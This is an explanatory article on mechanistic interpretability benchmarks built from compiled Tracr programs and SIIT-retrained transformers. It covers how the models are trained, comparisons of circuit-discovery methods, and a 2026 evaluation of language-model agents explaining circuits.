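The October 2025 version of *InterpBench* compares the weights of three models for one task, which is to compute the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One model was compiled, one was trained in the ordinary way, and one was trained with Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), which makes a transformer follow a chosen circuit. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between histograms of the weights, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from the ordinary model was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model.

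A histogram ignores how the weights are arranged, so similar histograms don't show that two networks behave alike. The researchers also ran ACDC with a range of thresholds, disabled the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for ordinary models had an average correlation of 0.57 with those for compiled models and 0.80 with those for SIIT models.

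Circuits also tend to be easier to find in compiled models. On all but five tasks, ACDC ranked the true connections at least as well in the compiled model as in the SIIT version. This mostly supports Thurnherr and Scheurer's assumption, but a method can do better on the more realistic model, as ACDC did on those five tasks.

TracrBench's programs may be more realistic than its weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* extracted programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. When the transformers also worked on inputs longer than those in training, the extracted programs were often simple and readable, so some trained models appear to run the kind of program in TracrBench.

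### Training new models to follow the programs

No published study appears to have run an interpretability method on TracrBench's original compiled models. Later researchers have instead used its programs to train new transformers with SIIT.

SIIT trains a new transformer using the compiled model as a reference. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled model usually has one or two. Each compiled head is paired with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP with the MLP in the same layer. The unpaired components of the new model should not affect the answer.

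Training uses interchange interventions, in which the model processes one input with some of its activations replaced by those it would have on another input. For the letter-counting program, for example, the first input could be [c, x, a], for which the correct output is [0, 1/2, 1/3], and the other could be [x, x, x]. Training combines three losses, which penalise different errors.

1. The interchange loss compares the two models after the same swap. In the compiled model, the first MLP marks which tokens are x. With its activations from [x, x, x], the output changes to [1, 1, 1]. The new model must give the same output when its own first MLP undergoes this swap.
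2. The strictness loss covers components without a partner. After a swap in one of these, the new model must still output [0, 1/2, 1/3].
3. The behaviour loss applies when nothing is swapped, and penalises any difference from the correct output.

An older method, Interchange Intervention Training, lacks the strictness loss. In models trained that way, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

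*InterpBench* used a variant of SIIT for its 59 TracrBench programs. This variant added the three losses together and swapped about half of the unpaired components at once, so that one could not serve as a backup for another. All 59 models scored at least 99.9% on ordinary accuracy and on both kinds of swap.

The added realism makes the ground truth less certain. In tests on 16 other SIIT models, replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with average values, or with values from another input, had almost no effect. Replacing them with zeros sometimes had a large effect. In one model, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that zeroing activations is widely considered unreliable.

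SIIT also determines only which head or MLP does each job, not how a head does it or which directions in the residual stream hold each variable. The original compiled models specify both, so they remain the better test for a method meant to find individual variables.

### What the retrained models have shown so far

*InterpBench* compared circuit-discovery methods on those 16 other models and none of the 59 from TracrBench. ACDC did best, although its lead over edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. The latter estimates each connection's importance by averaging gradients over a series of intermediate points. Plain edge attribution patching, which uses the gradient at a single point, did worst.

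The researchers found that gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. This may explain why the plain version did so badly. Retraining therefore doesn't guarantee usable gradients, and a method's low score may still be partly due to the test models.

The choice of models can also change which method looks better. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, some compiled with Tracr, found ACDC about as good as subnetwork probing, a method that learns which of a model's components are unnecessary. On the 16 SIIT models, ACDC was clearly better.

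Tan and colleagues tried to extend the collection with 30 more TracrBench programs. One program did not compile within the time limit, 21 of the models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs after SIIT training, and the other eight were usable. Programs that are hard to train are therefore probably under-represented among the retrained models. Judging by their descriptions, 41 of the 59 programs in *InterpBench* process each entry separately, a much larger share than in TracrBench's test set.

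### How many independent tests are there?

Programs that differ only in their lookup tables, such as the ones that compute sines and factorials, are the same problem for a circuit-discovery method. This probably explains many of the 48 duplicates that Tan and colleagues left out, though they don't report how many of the 48 came from TracrBench.

Together with the eight cases they duplicate, they make up 56 cases with at most eight different circuits. These are still worth somewhat more than eight tests, because each network has its own weights and a method might succeed on one and fail on another. A standard formula gives a rough idea of their value. If $n$ cases form groups of equal size $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent cases is

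$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Eight groups of seven cases are equivalent to 8 independent tests if results within each group have a correlation of 1, and to 14 if the correlation is 0.5. Treating all 56 cases as independent would make their average look far more precise than it is.

Tan and colleagues also looked for less exact similarities, grouping cases whose programs or circuits matched under any of five checks, either directly or through a chain of matches. The 41 cases they kept, including the eight new ones, formed 23 groups. They used the 25 cases in seven of these groups for training and tuning, and held out the 16 cases in the other 16 groups for the final test.

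One method trains a graph neural network on known circuits, then uses it to find circuits in new models. The network scores each connection using information from related connections. Edge AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside it. The network's median edge AUROC on the 16 held-out cases was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a control that could not share information between connections.

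This is weak evidence about TracrBench in particular, because only one of the eight new models was in the held-out set. The size of the advantage depends on how the curve behind the score is drawn. The main result used circuits of ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues used every possible score threshold instead, the medians were 0.945 and 0.858.

A method can also have a high edge AUROC but identify the circuit poorly. Suppose a model has 260 connections, of which 15 belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 20 wrong connections first, followed by the 15 right ones. Its edge AUROC is 225/245, or 0.92, but its top 15 choices are all wrong. When Tan and colleagues allowed their method to choose no more connections than the true circuit has, a median of 53% of its choices were correct, and it found 46% of the circuit. Plain edge attribution patching did better on both measures, although it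 came last in the *InterpBench* comparison.

### Comparing and explaining algorithms

To study whether two networks run the same algorithm, Sun and Toneva used the task of checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of their six programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by other means. For each program, they used SIIT to train 100 transformers of varying sizes and weights to follow it.

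Their method compares the networks' internal activations and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Networks that followed the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between the two families. The method could therefore tell the algorithms apart in a case where the answer was known. However, SIIT had aligned all 100 variants of a program with the same compiled model, so they may resemble one another more than independently trained networks would.

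Sun and Toneva say they built their programs from those in *InterpBench*. Two of these programs, one that checks whether all entries are equal and one that counts the smaller entries, match tasks that *InterpBench* took from TracrBench, so Sun and Toneva probably used some TracrBench programs indirectly.

The largest use of the retrained models is a test of language-model agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). The test covers 84 circuits from *InterpBench*, with 163 components that the researchers labelled using the original programs. They don't report how many of the circuits come from TracrBench, but 59 (70%) do, according to the task list in *InterpBench*.

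The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent can make another, up to three in total. It then assigns each component one of five roles, describes what the component does, and states the overall task. Two language models grade the descriptions and task statements, and the lower grade counts.

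| Language model | Correct roles | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. Every attention head in the benchmark either summarises several positions or moves a value between positions, while most MLPs transform one value into another. Someone who gave every head and every MLP the most common label for its type would label 104 of the 163 components correctly (64%) without examining any of the models.

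Agents can also identify the task without interpreting the network, because they see examples of its behaviour. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same language model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network. The component descriptions are therefore better evidence of interpretability skill than the task score.

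Khan and colleagues also tested three of the language models on a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. The circuit adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the benchmark, described one correctly and seven incorrectly. It often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. One circuit is a small sample, but here the benchmark ranking poorly predicted performance on a trained model.
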